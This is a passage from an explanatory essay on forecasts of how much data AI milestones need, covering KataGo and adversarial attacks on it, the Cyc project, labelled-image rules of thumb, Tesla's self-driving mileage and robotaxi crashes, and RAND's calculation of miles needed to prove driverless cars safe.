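Far more volunteers joined than Pascutto had expected, and within a few years their program was stronger than the best professionals. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, tested a long series of Leela Zero's networks in games against ELF OpenGo, which had itself beaten professionals. The last several networks were much stronger than ELF. Leela Zero's success was not fully independent, because it had also learned from games by ELF's networks, and its final network was twice as large as ELF's. But programming errors had also slowed its learning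 during the first 10 to 15 percent of the run.

### How KataGo cut the cost

Facebook trained ELF on 2,000 graphics processors for about two weeks, or 74 processor-years. Wu trained KataGo on an average of 26 to 27 processors of the same type for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years, about one fiftieth of ELF's total. KataGo beat ELF in 60 to 64 percent of their games. Its training total was also about 1,200 times smaller than Pascutto's 1,700 years, although Wu's processors were faster than a home graphics card and AlphaGo Zero's final version may have been stronger than KataGo was then.

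To find out where the savings came from, Wu repeated the first two days of training several times, leaving out one improvement each time. He then estimated how much longer each weakened version needed to reach the same strength.

| Improvement | How it helps | Extra training time without it |
|---|---|---|
| Deep search on only a quarter of the turns | The program finishes more games for the same computing | 1.37 times |
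| Trying unlikely moves, then removing the bad ones from the training examples | The program finds surprising good moves without learning to expect bad ones | 1.25 times |
| Combining information from the whole board inside the network | Distant stones can affect the choice of a local move | 1.60 times |
| Predicting the opponent's reply as well | Each position provides an additional lesson | 1.30 times |
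| Predicting the final score and the owner of each point | The network gets feedback on which region it misjudged | 1.65 times |
| Supplying some Go concepts, such as certain capturing sequences | The network doesn't have to discover them | 1.55 times |

The search improvement resolves a conflict between the network's two tasks, judging who is ahead and choosing moves. Each game provides only one result from which to learn who is ahead, a win or a loss, so playing many quick games helps. Learning which moves are good requires a deep search, which slows the game. KataGo examined up to 600 positions, later 1,000, on a quarter of its turns and only 100 or 200 on the rest. It learned to choose moves only from the deeply searched turns.

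Predicting ownership addresses the same shortage of information. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the result alone doesn't show where the mistake was. When the network also has to predict who will own each of the 361 points, its errors show up in that corner.

The six factors multiply to 9.1, well short of 50. Wu suspects the product is too low, because several improvements were still becoming more valuable when the two-day tests ended. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from engineering. KataGo also began with a small network, which needed less compute, and moved to larger ones as training went on.

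The number of games fell much less than the amount of computing, from about 20 million for ELF to 4.2 million for KataGo, or roughly a fifth as many. Most of the reduction in computing came from using less of it per game. With its later settings, KataGo searched an average of 400 positions per move, compared with 1,600 for ELF. A forecast of the number of games needed would have missed this, because the same number of games can involve very different amounts of computing.

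Nobody has shown that 4.2 million games is the minimum for superhuman play, and a different game might need a different method. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) warns that the division of effort that suited KataGo in Go may not suit chess. Lower targets already took little computation in Wu's time. He reports that several people had trained KataGo from scratch to strong amateur level within days on a single graphics processor.

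KataGo also kept improving long after its first run. According to KataGo's training website, 1,385 volunteers contributed another 93 million training games to a public run between November 2020 and April 2026. The strongest reliably rated network at that point came from an outside researcher, who trained it mostly on the existing public games using a new optimiser (the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters).

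### Opponents that beat superhuman programs

All these comparisons measure strength against people or against other programs that play conventionally. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) tested KataGo against an opponent trained only to beat it. The researchers kept KataGo fixed and let the attacking program play it repeatedly until it found a weakness. The attacker learned to draw KataGo into a particular kind of blunder without becoming good at Go.

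In the most effective attack, KataGo's stones form a ring around a small group of the attacker's stones. The attacker gradually surrounds the ring from outside, and KataGo does not react until it is too late to save its stones. The attack worked even when KataGo examined 10 million positions before each move, so deeper search did not reliably remove the weakness. One of the researchers learned the strategy and used it to beat KataGo without help from a computer.

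More self-play training had not solved the problem either. The attacked networks had received over 15,000 processor-days of training, about 30 times as much as the first KataGo to overtake ELF. In self-play both sides are copies of the same program, and if neither steers towards such rings, another million games will contain few examples of them. Anyone who claims that some number of games is enough for superhuman Go therefore needs to specify which opponents the program must beat. Five million games were enough to surpass the program that defeated Lee Sedol, but even after far more training, KataGo could still lose to an amateur who knew the trick.

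KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from the attacks to the program's training data. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) tested the repaired versions against newly trained attackers. One attacker won 65 percent of its games against the December 2023 version, which examined 4,096 positions per move. The developer added examples of that attack too. Another attacker, using a larger ring, then won 56 percent of its games against the May 2024 version, even though KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move.

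The repairs made the attacks harder, since the original attack had won more often against KataGo without them. The researchers also tried repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of neural network, but new attackers defeated those programs too. The shapes inside the rings varied between attacks, and a human player could easily handle all of them.

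## A million facts and ten million labelled examples

The forecasts about speech and Go each concerned one skill, but computer scientists have also proposed data thresholds for machine intelligence in general. Two became well known. One was a million facts that people would write into a computer, and the other was ten million examples that people would label.

### A million frames in ten years

Douglas Lenat, a former Stanford professor, began the Cyc project in 1984 at an industry research consortium in Texas. He wanted to give a computer common sense by writing it down, one statement at a time. The programs of the time that imitated human experts lacked it. Lenat and Feigenbaum (1987) warned in *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* that a program for diagnosing skin diseases might decide that a ten-year-old car with reddish spots had measles.

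Lenat's team went through encyclopedia articles and wrote down what each author had assumed the reader already knew. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) gives the example "Napoleon died on St. Helena. Wellington was saddened." A reader concludes that Wellington outlived Napoleon and heard of the death, but a computer can't unless somebody has told it that people live for one continuous stretch of time and react only to events they know about.

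Lenat expected the handwork to be temporary. Two of his earlier programs had made discoveries from a small stock of knowledge and then stalled, and he concluded that a program learns quickly only when it already contains a lot of knowledge. He planned for people to write down knowledge until the program could add more by reading than they could by hand. Later, the program would do its own research.

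Lenat and Feigenbaum forecast that fewer than a million frames would bring a significant gain in performance. A frame is a record about one concept, with slots for its properties. They expected the work to take about 200 person-years, $50 million and a decade. They expected the system to then learn by reading for roughly another decade and reach human breadth and depth of knowledge.

The figure of a million came from three estimates of how much people know. The Cyc team multiplied 30,000 encyclopedia articles by 30 frames each to get 900,000. A Japanese dictionary project counted 200,000 words, with one frame per word for each of a few languages. Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, assumed that people form four lasting memories an hour until adulthood. Lenat and Feigenbaum allowed 200,000 hours for growing up, which gives 800,000 memories.

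The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the three estimates count different things (articles, words and memories) and each depends on a rough multiplier. They also measure what an adult knows, whereas the forecast depended on how much a program must know before it can learn from text. Lenat and Feigenbaum put that at 20 to 50 percent of the million. They reasoned that a program with 30 percent of the concepts would have a 30 percent chance of already knowing the one it needed for an analogy. This assumes that useful analogies are spread evenly over all concepts, which they said they assumed because they lacked data.

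They were open about their doubts. They ranked their claims by confidence and put the timetable last, with only "suggestive evidence" that anyone could carry out the programme before 2000. The 1985 paper had also set tests that the project could fail. At the time, each new article required dozens of new common-sense frames, and the team guessed that after a few thousand articles the rate would settle at about one new frame for every ten.

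By 1989 Cyc had about half a million entries. In *When Will Machines Learn?*, Lenat (1989) expected it to have about 5 million by mid-1990 and 50 million by the end of 1994. He expected that at roughly that point it would take less work to let the system learn mostly on its own from online texts. He jokingly answered the title's question with "September 1, 1994", exactly ten years after the project began. The estimate had grown from under a million frames to 50 million entries, but the date had not changed. A frame can hold many entries, so part of the increase may come from the change of unit.

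### Past the million

Lenat (1995) reported in *CYC* that the team had written about a million axioms, or general statements, using about 100,000 concepts. This had taken 100 person-years, half the labour that had been forecast in 1987. Lenat described the million axioms as the "critical mass" that would let the system start learning from text in the mid-1990s, and thought Cyc was approaching this transition.

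Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford, had questioned Cyc in a short session in 1994. According to Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002), Pratt found that Cyc had information that soup comes in eight-ounce quantities but not that people die without food. This was only one short session, but few independent experts ever got to test Cyc.

The project continued for decades. Lenat and Marcus (2023), in *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, count tens of millions of handwritten assertions.

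| Year | Size of Cyc | Labour and money |
|---|---|---|
| 1987, forecast | under 1 million frames | 200 person-years, $50 million |
| 1989 | about 500,000 entries | not given |
| 1995 | about 1 million axioms | 100 person-years |
| 2002 | 1.5 million assertions | 600 person-years, $60 million |
| 2023 | tens of millions of assertions | 2,000 person-years |

In *Cyc*, a critical history of the project, Liu puts the final totals at 30 million rules and $200 million. Cyc passed a million axioms, the unit Lenat used in 1995, many times over. It may never have reached the 50 million entries of the 1989 forecast, so a defender could say that nobody tested the larger threshold. But by 2023 Cyc had still not crossed over to learning by reading. Lenat and Marcus write that software had sped up the work, but that people still checked every axiom by hand before adding it.

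Lenat's estimates of Cyc's chances varied. In 1989 he fully expected it to set off a renaissance in machine learning, but in 1995 he wrote that the founders knew at the start they had "little chance". The profile *Doug Lenat* quotes him as saying that anyone with a 2 to 10 percent chance of dramatically changing the world should take it. The dates he published implied much more confidence than those odds.

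### What Cyc could do

Lenat and Marcus, a cognitive scientist, defend Cyc as a system that can explain its answers. In their example, a parent sees a daughter take her first step, and Cyc is asked whether the parent is smiling. Cyc has rules that people love their children, that a first step is an accomplishment, that people are happy when someone they love accomplishes something, and that happy people smile. It assumes that the parent is not smiling and combines the rules until it reaches a contradiction, which gives it an argument that the parent is smiling. Each rule is only usually true, so the conclusion is only likely, but a user can inspect every step. Lenat and Marcus report that Cyc often builds arguments of a hundred steps within seconds.

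Cycorp, which took over the project in 1994, had contracts with the US Defense Department and a large drug company, and it easily won a Defense competition for intelligent databases in 1998. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a partner company was using Cyc to help the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. Doctors could type a request in ordinary English, and the system was meant to explain why it chose each patient.

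Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, calls the Cyc project "a magnificent experiment", though he says he never managed to use the system. Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025), in *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, observe that the goal of a comprehensive knowledge resource like Cyc persists. All this shows that the handwritten knowledge had uses, but it isn't evidence that Cyc reached the milestone of learning mostly by itself.

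### Why counting facts didn't work

The number of facts in Cyc depended on how its team wrote them, so a better-written version could cover more with fewer statements. For example, it would take about a hundred million statements to record that no moose is a mouse, and to do the same for every other pair among the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The team instead gave Cyc the biological family tree and one rule, that two groups have no members in common unless one is part of the other. Lenat called the exact count "a red herring" for this reason in the 1995 article where he also called a million axioms a critical mass.

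The count also leaves out the work of using the facts. In 1987 Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed that intelligence needed no sophisticated new way of reasoning, because knowledge was the bottleneck. But Cyc had 20 specialised reasoning programs by 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023, for jobs such as balancing chemical equations. The team switched off its general-purpose reasoner after it ran out of time on more than a million queries in a row. This history partly supports Pratt, who had argued that the real need was for better reasoning.

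Lenat also claimed that learning from text could not get far without a large handwritten base of facts. In his 1995 article, he gave the example "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence" and wrote that statistics about words do not resolve questions such as who "they" are. Language models now answer such questions routinely, although they learn by predicting text and start with no handwritten facts. Lenat was right that a learner starting with nothing learns slowly, since these models read far more than any person does.

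### The textbook rule

The second threshold comes from the other tradition, in which programs learn from examples. *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), the standard textbook on large neural networks, gives "a rough rule of thumb" for supervised learning, in which each example comes with the right answer. The rule is that, as of 2016, such a program usually performs acceptably once it has about 5,000 labelled examples of each category, and equals or beats people once it has 10 million or more in total. The book also describes learning from smaller datasets, especially with the help of unlabelled examples, as an important area of research.

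The rule includes a date, a method and the word "rough", but it doesn't specify a task or a test of human performance. It describes the numbers as sufficient but not as necessary. In *Deep Learning Rules of Thumb*, Macaluso tells readers that they "need at least 5,000 observations per category", and 10 million for human performance. This version drops the date and the word "rough", and turns an amount that was usually sufficient into a minimum.

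Even in 2016, the rule was too optimistic about how much data is enough for some tasks. Google trained a translation system that year on far more than ten million pairs of sentences, but Yonghui Wu and colleagues reported in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) that bilingual raters still scored human translations higher.

### ImageNet and the human benchmark

The number was already wrong as a minimum before the book came out. The yearly ImageNet competition used about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training. Programs could make five guesses per test picture, since a photograph often shows several things. The error rate was the share of pictures for which all five guesses were wrong.

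In *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2015), Olga Russakovsky and colleagues had two people take the test to find out how well humans do. One practised on 500 pictures, then labelled 1,500 and got 5.1 percent wrong. In February 2015, Kaiming He and colleagues at Microsoft reported an error rate of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers*. Their network had learned from about an eighth as many examples as the textbook's ten million. It had about 1,200 pictures per category, also well below the 5,000 that the book gives for merely acceptable performance.

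The human benchmark was one careful person's score. The second annotator, who had practised less, got 12 percent wrong, and a program had already beaten that score in the 2013 competition. The categories also favour machines, because they include more than a hundred breeds of dog, which most people never learn to tell apart. He's team warned that their result did not mean that machines recognised objects better than people in general. So image recognition had reached one version of the milestone, on photographs like those in the training set.

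### Ten examples, or none

People who train image classifiers soon found they needed far fewer labels. Warden (2017), in *How many images do you need to train a neural network?*, proposes 1,000 representative images per category for a network trained from scratch. If the network has already learned to recognise other objects in photographs, ten or twenty images are usually enough for a new category. The reduction is smaller for very different pictures, such as x-rays or satellite images.

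Alexander Kolesnikov and colleagues at Google measured the effect in *Big Transfer* (2019). They trained a network on 300 million pictures with error-prone labels generated by software. After further training on only ten ImageNet photographs per category, 10,000 in all, the network ranked the correct label first for 76.8 percent of test pictures.

OpenAI's CLIP needed no ImageNet labels. Alec Radford and colleagues, who described it in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), trained it to match 400 million pictures from the internet with the text that accompanied them. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and picks the closest match. Researchers call this zero-shot classification, and they call learning from a handful of examples few-shot learning. CLIP's first choice was right for 76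 percent of ImageNet test pictures. Its top five choices included the right answer 95 percent of the time, about as often as the careful human annotator's did.

But CLIP was right only 88 percent of the time on handwritten digits, and a very simple program trained on labelled digits did better. Few of CLIP's training pictures had looked like handwritten digits.

Whether CLIP confirms or refutes the textbook number depends on what counts as a label. CLIP used forty times the ten million labelled examples if captions count, but none if only categories chosen by human annotators do. Similarly, wav2vec 2.0 used either ten minutes of speech or 53,000 hours, depending on what one counts.

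Most of the information in a labelled image is in the picture. Choosing one category out of 1,000 conveys at most about 10 bits, so all 1.2 million ImageNet labels come to roughly 1.5 megabytes, less than a single large photograph. A network can learn much of what it needs about edges, textures and shapes from pictures that nobody has labelled for the task. Cyc, by contrast, could connect each fact only to other statements, however much the fact meant to the person who wrote it. Lenat and Marcus concede that it may be impossible to express even in English what a cat looks like or how to use a can opener.

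## Self-driving at Tesla, from six billion miles to ten billion

A person driving a car produces labelled examples without trying to, because the cameras record the scene and the car records how the driver uses the wheel and pedals. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dossier written to win approval in Europe, describes a neural network that learns from such examples to imitate safe human driving. With millions of cars on the road, Tesla can collect this data on a scale no rival can match. Elon Musk has twice said how many miles would be needed.

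### Six billion miles for regulators

In *Master Plan, Part Deux*, Musk (2016) expected worldwide regulatory approval of self-driving to require "something on the order of 6 billion miles". When he wrote this, on 20 July 2016, what he called "fleet learning" was adding just over 3 million miles a day. He expected a long delay before regulators approved the software, even after it had become far better than the average driver, and he thought the delay would vary widely from place to place.

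At the 2016 rate the fleet would have needed

6,000,000,000 / 3,000,000 = 2,000 days

which ends on 10 January 2022. Musk gave no date himself and presumably expected the fleet to grow, so this is the latest date that his numbers imply.

It isn't clear which miles he meant. In the same document he wrote that drivers would soon have covered about 180 million miles with Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, which had been on the road for nine months. At 3 million miles a day, that would have taken only two months, so the daily figure probably included miles that people drove themselves. If those miles count, Tesla passed six billion long ago, since its European dossier lists 21 billion miles of manual driving in North America in 2024 alone. The fleet reached six billion miles with Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's later and more capable software, around the end of September 2025, more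 than three and a half years after the date his figures implied.

Tesla did not have worldwide approval at either mileage. When it wrote the dossier, its customers had driven 6.5 billion miles with FSD, and it was asking for exemptions from European rules for a version that a driver must supervise. By the autumn of 2026, that version was available in nine EU countries, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”* (苏, 2026), a Chinese news report on Tesla's quarterly results.

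Besides its total mileage, Tesla offered the Europeans evidence from 793,000 miles of driving by its own engineers in eight European countries and more than 230,000 tests at particular junctions, crossings and roundabouts in six cities. In the United States, the federal safety regulator sent Tesla 21 requests about how it had certified the Cybercab, a taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals. Texas and Florida let the company run taxis with no driver, while California still requires a monitor in the car. Musk was right that approval would vary by jurisdiction, but that variation makes a single worldwide mileage threshold hard to defend.

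### Ten billion miles for the software

Musk made the second forecast on 8 January 2026. Nvidia had just announced that it would work with carmakers on self-driving, and Tesla supporters were arguing online that Nvidia would be far behind in real-world training. CleanTechnica quotes Musk's reply that "Roughly 10 billion miles of training data is needed" for safe unsupervised driving, in which software drives and no person is responsible for watching and taking over.

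Electrek's *Elon Musk moves goalpost again* (2026) presented the new figure as a revision of the old one, although the old one was about approval. (Musk also gave the 2016 figure in kilometres, as 10 billion, so he was probably rounding both times.)

Electrek also raised the better objection that if Musk already believed safe unsupervised driving needed ten billion miles, he should have expected to miss his own deadline. In December 2025, when the fleet had driven about 7 billion miles with FSD, he had been promising driverless cars in Austin, Texas, within weeks. In an argument about Nvidia, though, a high number favours Tesla, because a newcomer would have to collect all those miles from zero.

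### The count passes ten billion

Tesla publishes a running total of the miles its customers have driven with FSD switched on. Most of those miles are recent, according to the yearly figures in *Tesla FSD Hits 10 Billion Miles* (2026), a post by Basenor, which sells Tesla accessories.

| Year | Miles with FSD switched on |
|---|---|
| 2021 | about 6 million |
| 2022 | about 80 million |
| 2023 | about 670 million |
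| 2024 | about 2.25 billion |
| 2025 | about 4.25 billion |

These add up to about 7.3 billion, close to the total CleanTechnica found on Tesla's counter in January 2026. Electrek expected the fleet to reach ten billion around July. CleanTechnica assumed the pace of the previous few months would continue and estimated that it would take about eight more months, until September. The fleet passed ten billion in early May, sooner than both estimates, because it was driving more miles each day. Electrek later reported that the daily rate rose from 14 million miles at the start of the year to 29 million by late April.

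Tesla's fleet reached 12 billion miles on Full Self-Driving in July, according to Basenor's *Tesla FSD Now 2x Safer Than Manual Driving Across 12B Miles*. If the fleet at least kept up its April pace, it passed 15 billion by late October.

### What the odometer counts

The software drove every mile in the total while a person in the driver's seat was supposed to be watching. Many of those miles were on easy roads. In 2025, North American cars with Tesla's newer computer did 63 percent of their FSD miles on highways and 4 percent on local access roads, such as residential streets. For Teslas that people drove themselves, the shares were 46 and 11 percent. But *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company, finds in Tesla's safety reports that the share of FSD miles on roads other than highways rose from 36 percent in November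 2025 to 42 percent in October 2026.

The total also combines miles driven on very different versions of the software. CleanTechnica's writer, who had owned FSD for six and a half years, asked whether miles full of failures in 2024 should count towards the ten billion, and whether the figure covers driving in snow or with low sun shining into the cameras. Musk's post does not settle either question.

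More importantly, Musk's forecast was about training data, and Tesla does not necessarily train on every mile it counts. Basenor reports that Tesla had used more than 1,000 lifetimes of driving for training. In its dossier, Tesla equates 6.5 billion miles with over 6,000 lifetimes, or about a million miles each. If both figures use the same definition of a lifetime, the training set came to somewhat more than a billion miles when the counter showed 12 billion, so Tesla may still have been far short of ten billion miles of training data.

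Tesla's total is far over ten billion miles if manual driving is counted. Software that learns by imitating people needs recordings of people driving, and a car running FSD mostly records the software's own behaviour. The most useful FSD recordings are probably of moments when the driver takes over. Teslas with modern safety features covered 25 billion miles under manual control in North America in 2025. If all of those miles could serve as training data, Tesla had more than ten billion available well before Musk named the figure. The counter on Tesla's safety page doesn't measure the training set or the data available for it.

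A large fleet is still valuable because Tesla can search its data for rare events. At 29 million miles a day, something that happens once in 100 million miles turns up about twice a week, compared with about once a month at the 2016 rate of 3 million miles a day. Tesla says its training clips include critical situations that most drivers never encounter, and Basenor reports that the company deliberately extracts such cases and trains on them. The number of miles therefore matters less than what Tesla selects from them.

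### Why customers' cars still need a driver

In April 2026, with the fleet approaching ten billion miles, an investor asked when unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars. Electrek's *Elon Musk pushes unsupervised FSD for consumer Teslas — again* (2026) quotes Musk's answer: "I'm just guessing here, but probably in the fourth quarter." Musk had earlier promised full autonomy by 2018 and unsupervised driving by June 2025.

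Musk gave two reasons for the delay, neither of them a shortage of miles. Tesla would have to confirm that the software was safe area by area, because of complex intersections, bad road markings and weather. He also thought it made no sense to release the current software widely when Tesla knew of "major architectural improvements" that would make it much safer. Those were due in version 15, which he called a complete overhaul and expected by early 2027 at the latest.

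Electrek objected that developers always have improvements waiting, so a company that waited for them would never release anything. That is too strong, since waiting a few months for a large gain in safety can be reasonable. But outsiders can't check how large the gain is. A new architecture can also change how much a system learns from each mile, so even if ten billion miles was a good estimate for version 14, it may not be for version 15.

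About four million Teslas have an older onboard computer, Hardware 3, and no amount of data will make them capable of unsupervised driving. On the same call Musk said that these cars "simply do not have the capability" for it. He blamed memory bandwidth, the speed at which the computer can move data in and out of memory, which is one eighth of Hardware 4's. A car has to react within a fraction of a second, so slow memory limits how large a network it can run. Musk's statement implies that Hardware 3's error floor is higher than safe driving allows, yet the FSD miles these cars drive still count towards the total.

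In 2016 Musk wrote that all Teslas would eventually have the hardware they needed. Some owners of Hardware 3 cars paid up to $15,000 for the software, according to The Next Web's *Musk says the ‘acid test’ for Tesla’s self-driving is sleeping through your commute* (2026). Tesla has offered them discounted trade-ins, or an upgrade that replaces the computer and every camera. Before the results call on 21 October, shareholders voted a question about free upgrades into fifth place, but Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla skipped it and answered questions with fewer votes.

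When asked about unsupervised driving in customers' cars, Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, said that version 15 would bring those cars the software that Tesla's taxis use, "somewhere around Q2 next year". That would be about a year after the fleet passed ten billion miles, roughly the delay that Electrek had allowed in January for training, testing and regulatory approval.

At the April pace, the total will be around 20 billion miles by the second quarter of 2027. If Tesla keeps to the new date, Musk's figure will have been within a factor of two or so of the mileage at which the cars arrived, which is good for a forecast of a data threshold. But that would not show that a lack of data had been delaying the cars, because the total would have doubled by then whether or not the new architecture needed more data.

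### Taxis without a driver

Tesla's taxis are the best evidence that ten billion miles were not needed. The company opened its Robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with 10 to 12 cars, each with a safety monitor in the front seat. It began removing the monitors on 22 January 2026, two weeks after Musk's post, when the FSD total was a little over seven billion miles.

At first Tesla moved the monitors to a second car that followed the Robotaxi, rather than removing them, and later switched to occasional remote control, according to Dow (2026) in *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*. By September the cars were running without monitors in Austin, Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa, according to James (2026) in *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*.

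Tesla claimed 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" on its July results call (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Dow points out that this is less than an average American drives in a lifetime. The total reached one million on 3 September and nearly two million by the end of the month.

On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million "autonomous" miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not specify whether this included rides with a monitor or testing before the service opened. The driverless cars covered about 100,000 miles a week between late July and early September and about 260,000 a week during the rest of September, growth of roughly 20 percent a week. If that growth continued, they had driven between 10 and 11 million miles by 2 December, excluding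 supervised rides. If it slowed to 10 percent a week, they had driven between 6 and 7 million. All 10 million miles could therefore be unsupervised, but Tesla's announcement doesn't establish that.

A defender of the ten-billion forecast could reply that Musk was talking about *safe* driving, or that a few hundred cars in chosen parts of six cities are a much easier case than a customer's car anywhere in the country. The second reply is reasonable, but it makes the forecast about a broader ability than the post describes. Tesla's plan for 2027 also starts with customers' cars only inside the taxi zones.

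There is also some doubt about how unsupervised the taxis are. Motorhead found five crash reports in which a remote operator had been driving the car, three of them from after Tesla began to remove the monitors. In four of the five, the car had stopped or could not go on by itself before the operator took control. Rescuing a stuck car is different from watching the road the whole time, so the miles between rescues can still be unsupervised. But the service depends on people to handle situations that the software can't. Motorhead found no similar case in more than 2,700 crash reports from competitors Waymo and Zoox.

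### Crashes with nobody in the driver's seat

The early taxis had 14 reported crashes in roughly 800,000 miles through February 2026, or one every 57,000 miles, most of them with a monitor on board. Electrek and The Next Web both put this at about four times the human rate. Motorhead counts 24 crashes by driverless cars from May to September. The cars had covered nearly two million miles without a driver by then, which is about one crash every 80,000 miles.

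Tesla's driverless taxis had about 18 crashes in their first million miles and about six in their second million, nearly all of which they drove in September. Motorhead presents the recent numbers as a sign that the taxis are getting worse, because crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September. But mileage rose much faster than crashes, so the monthly counts don't support that claim. The drop in crashes per mile is only weak evidence that the taxis are getting safer, because the counts are small and a company can file reports late.

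Comparing the taxis with human drivers is difficult because the taxi figures include trivial events. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes some of the first eight crashes involving Cybercabs, four of which had no driver. One car hit a pothole at 5 mph, another driver ran into the back of one in traffic, and one touched an SUV at 0.4 mph. Human drivers rarely report events this minor. On its safety page, Tesla cites a federal estimate that police never hear of 60 percent of crashes that damage only property. If the human figures included every scrape, the taxis would look better than "four times worse".

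Other crashes were more serious. One of the Cybercab crashes in Austin sent someone to hospital with a minor injury, although the car was going only 5 mph. Another Cybercab crashed at 53 mph in Florida, and Tesla reported the injuries as unknown. Motorhead also counts a driverless taxi crash that led to a hospital visit. Federal reports already included several driverless crashes by July, so Tesla's claim of zero notable incidents by then depends heavily on what counts as "notable".

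### Tesla's safety figures for supervised driving

Tesla bases its case for the safety of FSD on the much larger supervised mileage. In May 2026 its safety page listed one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. Much of this eightfold difference has nothing to do with the software, because the cars on American roads average more than 12 years old and many lack automatic emergency braking and similar features.

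Tesla calls a comparison within its own fleet the most direct one, and FSD's advantage there is smaller. Tesla found fewer major collisions with FSD than in Teslas that people drove themselves with those safety features working. The reduction ranged from 40 percent on local access roads to 50 percent on busier city streets and 69 percent on arterial roads. Among these three road types, FSD had driven the fewest miles on local access roads, where the benefit was smallest and where taxi rides begin and end.

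Even these figures may overstate how safe the software is, because drivers choose when to switch it on. If they turn FSD off in heavy rain or at a confusing junction, the riskiest miles are counted as manual driving. Tesla acknowledges in its dossier that it could not adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it warns against treating the differences as cause and effect.

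Motorhead argues that supervised driving is getting more dangerous as well. In the first nine months of 2026, airbags went off in 950 reported crashes of Teslas using driver assistance, up from about 350 a year earlier. Most of that increase must come from extra driving, because FSD miles more than doubled over the same period. The shift towards city streets explains some of the rest, since cars crash more often there than on highways.

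The largest difficulty in interpreting the collision rates is that a person supervises the software. Tesla attributes the low rates partly to drivers who take over when necessary. When a driver brakes in time to prevent a collision, the software's mistake isn't counted and the miles are recorded as safe. The rates therefore measure the safety of the software and an attentive driver together, while a driverless car has only the software. Data on how often people step in would help to separate the two, but James notes that Tesla has not published detailed figures of that kind even for its taxis.

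## Proving a driverless car safe by counting miles

Musk didn't explain how he arrived at his 2016 figure of six billion miles, which was the distance he thought it would take to convince regulators. In *Driving to Safety*, a report written a few months earlier for RAND, an American research institute, Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles it would take to prove a driverless car safe. They stated their assumptions, so a reader who disagrees with one can change it and redo the arithmetic.

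They began with the human record. In 2013 Americans had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles they drove. Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, had covered only 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015, too few to show whether its cars injured or killed people less often. (Kalra's spouse was a principal engineer on that project. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to safety*, the journal version of the report, state that neither the spouse nor Google influenced it.)

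### From 1.09 deaths to 275 million miles

Let R be the probability that a car gets through one mile without a death. If every mile carries the same risk and no mile affects another, the probability of getting through n miles is R^n. A dangerous car is unlikely to build up a long clean record, so such a record is evidence that the car is not dangerous. The confidence level C measures the strength of that evidence:

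C = 1 − R^n

Solving for n gives

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

At the human death rate R is 1 − 0.0000000109, so 95 percent confidence takes

n = ln(0.05) / ln(0.9999999891) ≈ 275 million miles

The 95 percent means that a car exactly as deadly as the average driver would drive 275 million miles without a death only 5 percent of the time. People easily misread the 95 percent as the probability that the car is safe.

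The figure is a minimum, because it allows no deaths at all. Even a car with a death rate 82 percent below the human one would have about a 42 percent chance of at least one death over that distance. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated how far a fleet must drive to measure its death rate to within 20 percent. Chance makes a count of x deaths vary by about √x, which gives a relative margin of error of 1.96/√x at 95 percent confidence. Setting that margin to 0.2 gives

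x = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

n = 96 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 8.8 billion miles

A regulator might only want to know whether the cars are better than people. If H is the human death rate and the cars' rate is lower by a fraction A, the distance is

n = (1 − A) / (A² × H) × (1.645 + z)²

The 1.645 sets the confidence at 95 percent, and z depends on the desired chance of detecting a real improvement. For cars that are 20 percent safer, the formula gives 5 billion miles for a 50 percent chance of detection (z = 0) and 11 billion for an 80 percent chance (z = 0.842). Both figures appear in the report and in the journal version, and they don't conflict. Musk's six billion is close to the smaller figure, but there is no evidence that he took it from there.

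| What the driving has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rate no higher than people's, if no such event occurs | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The rate itself, to within 20 percent | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| A rate 20 percent below people's, with an 80 percent chance of detection | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

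Measuring injury and crash rates takes far fewer miles than measuring death rates, because injuries and crashes happen more often. There are about 71 reported injuries for every death, so a fleet would record a given number of injuries in about one seventy-first of the distance it would take to record that many deaths.

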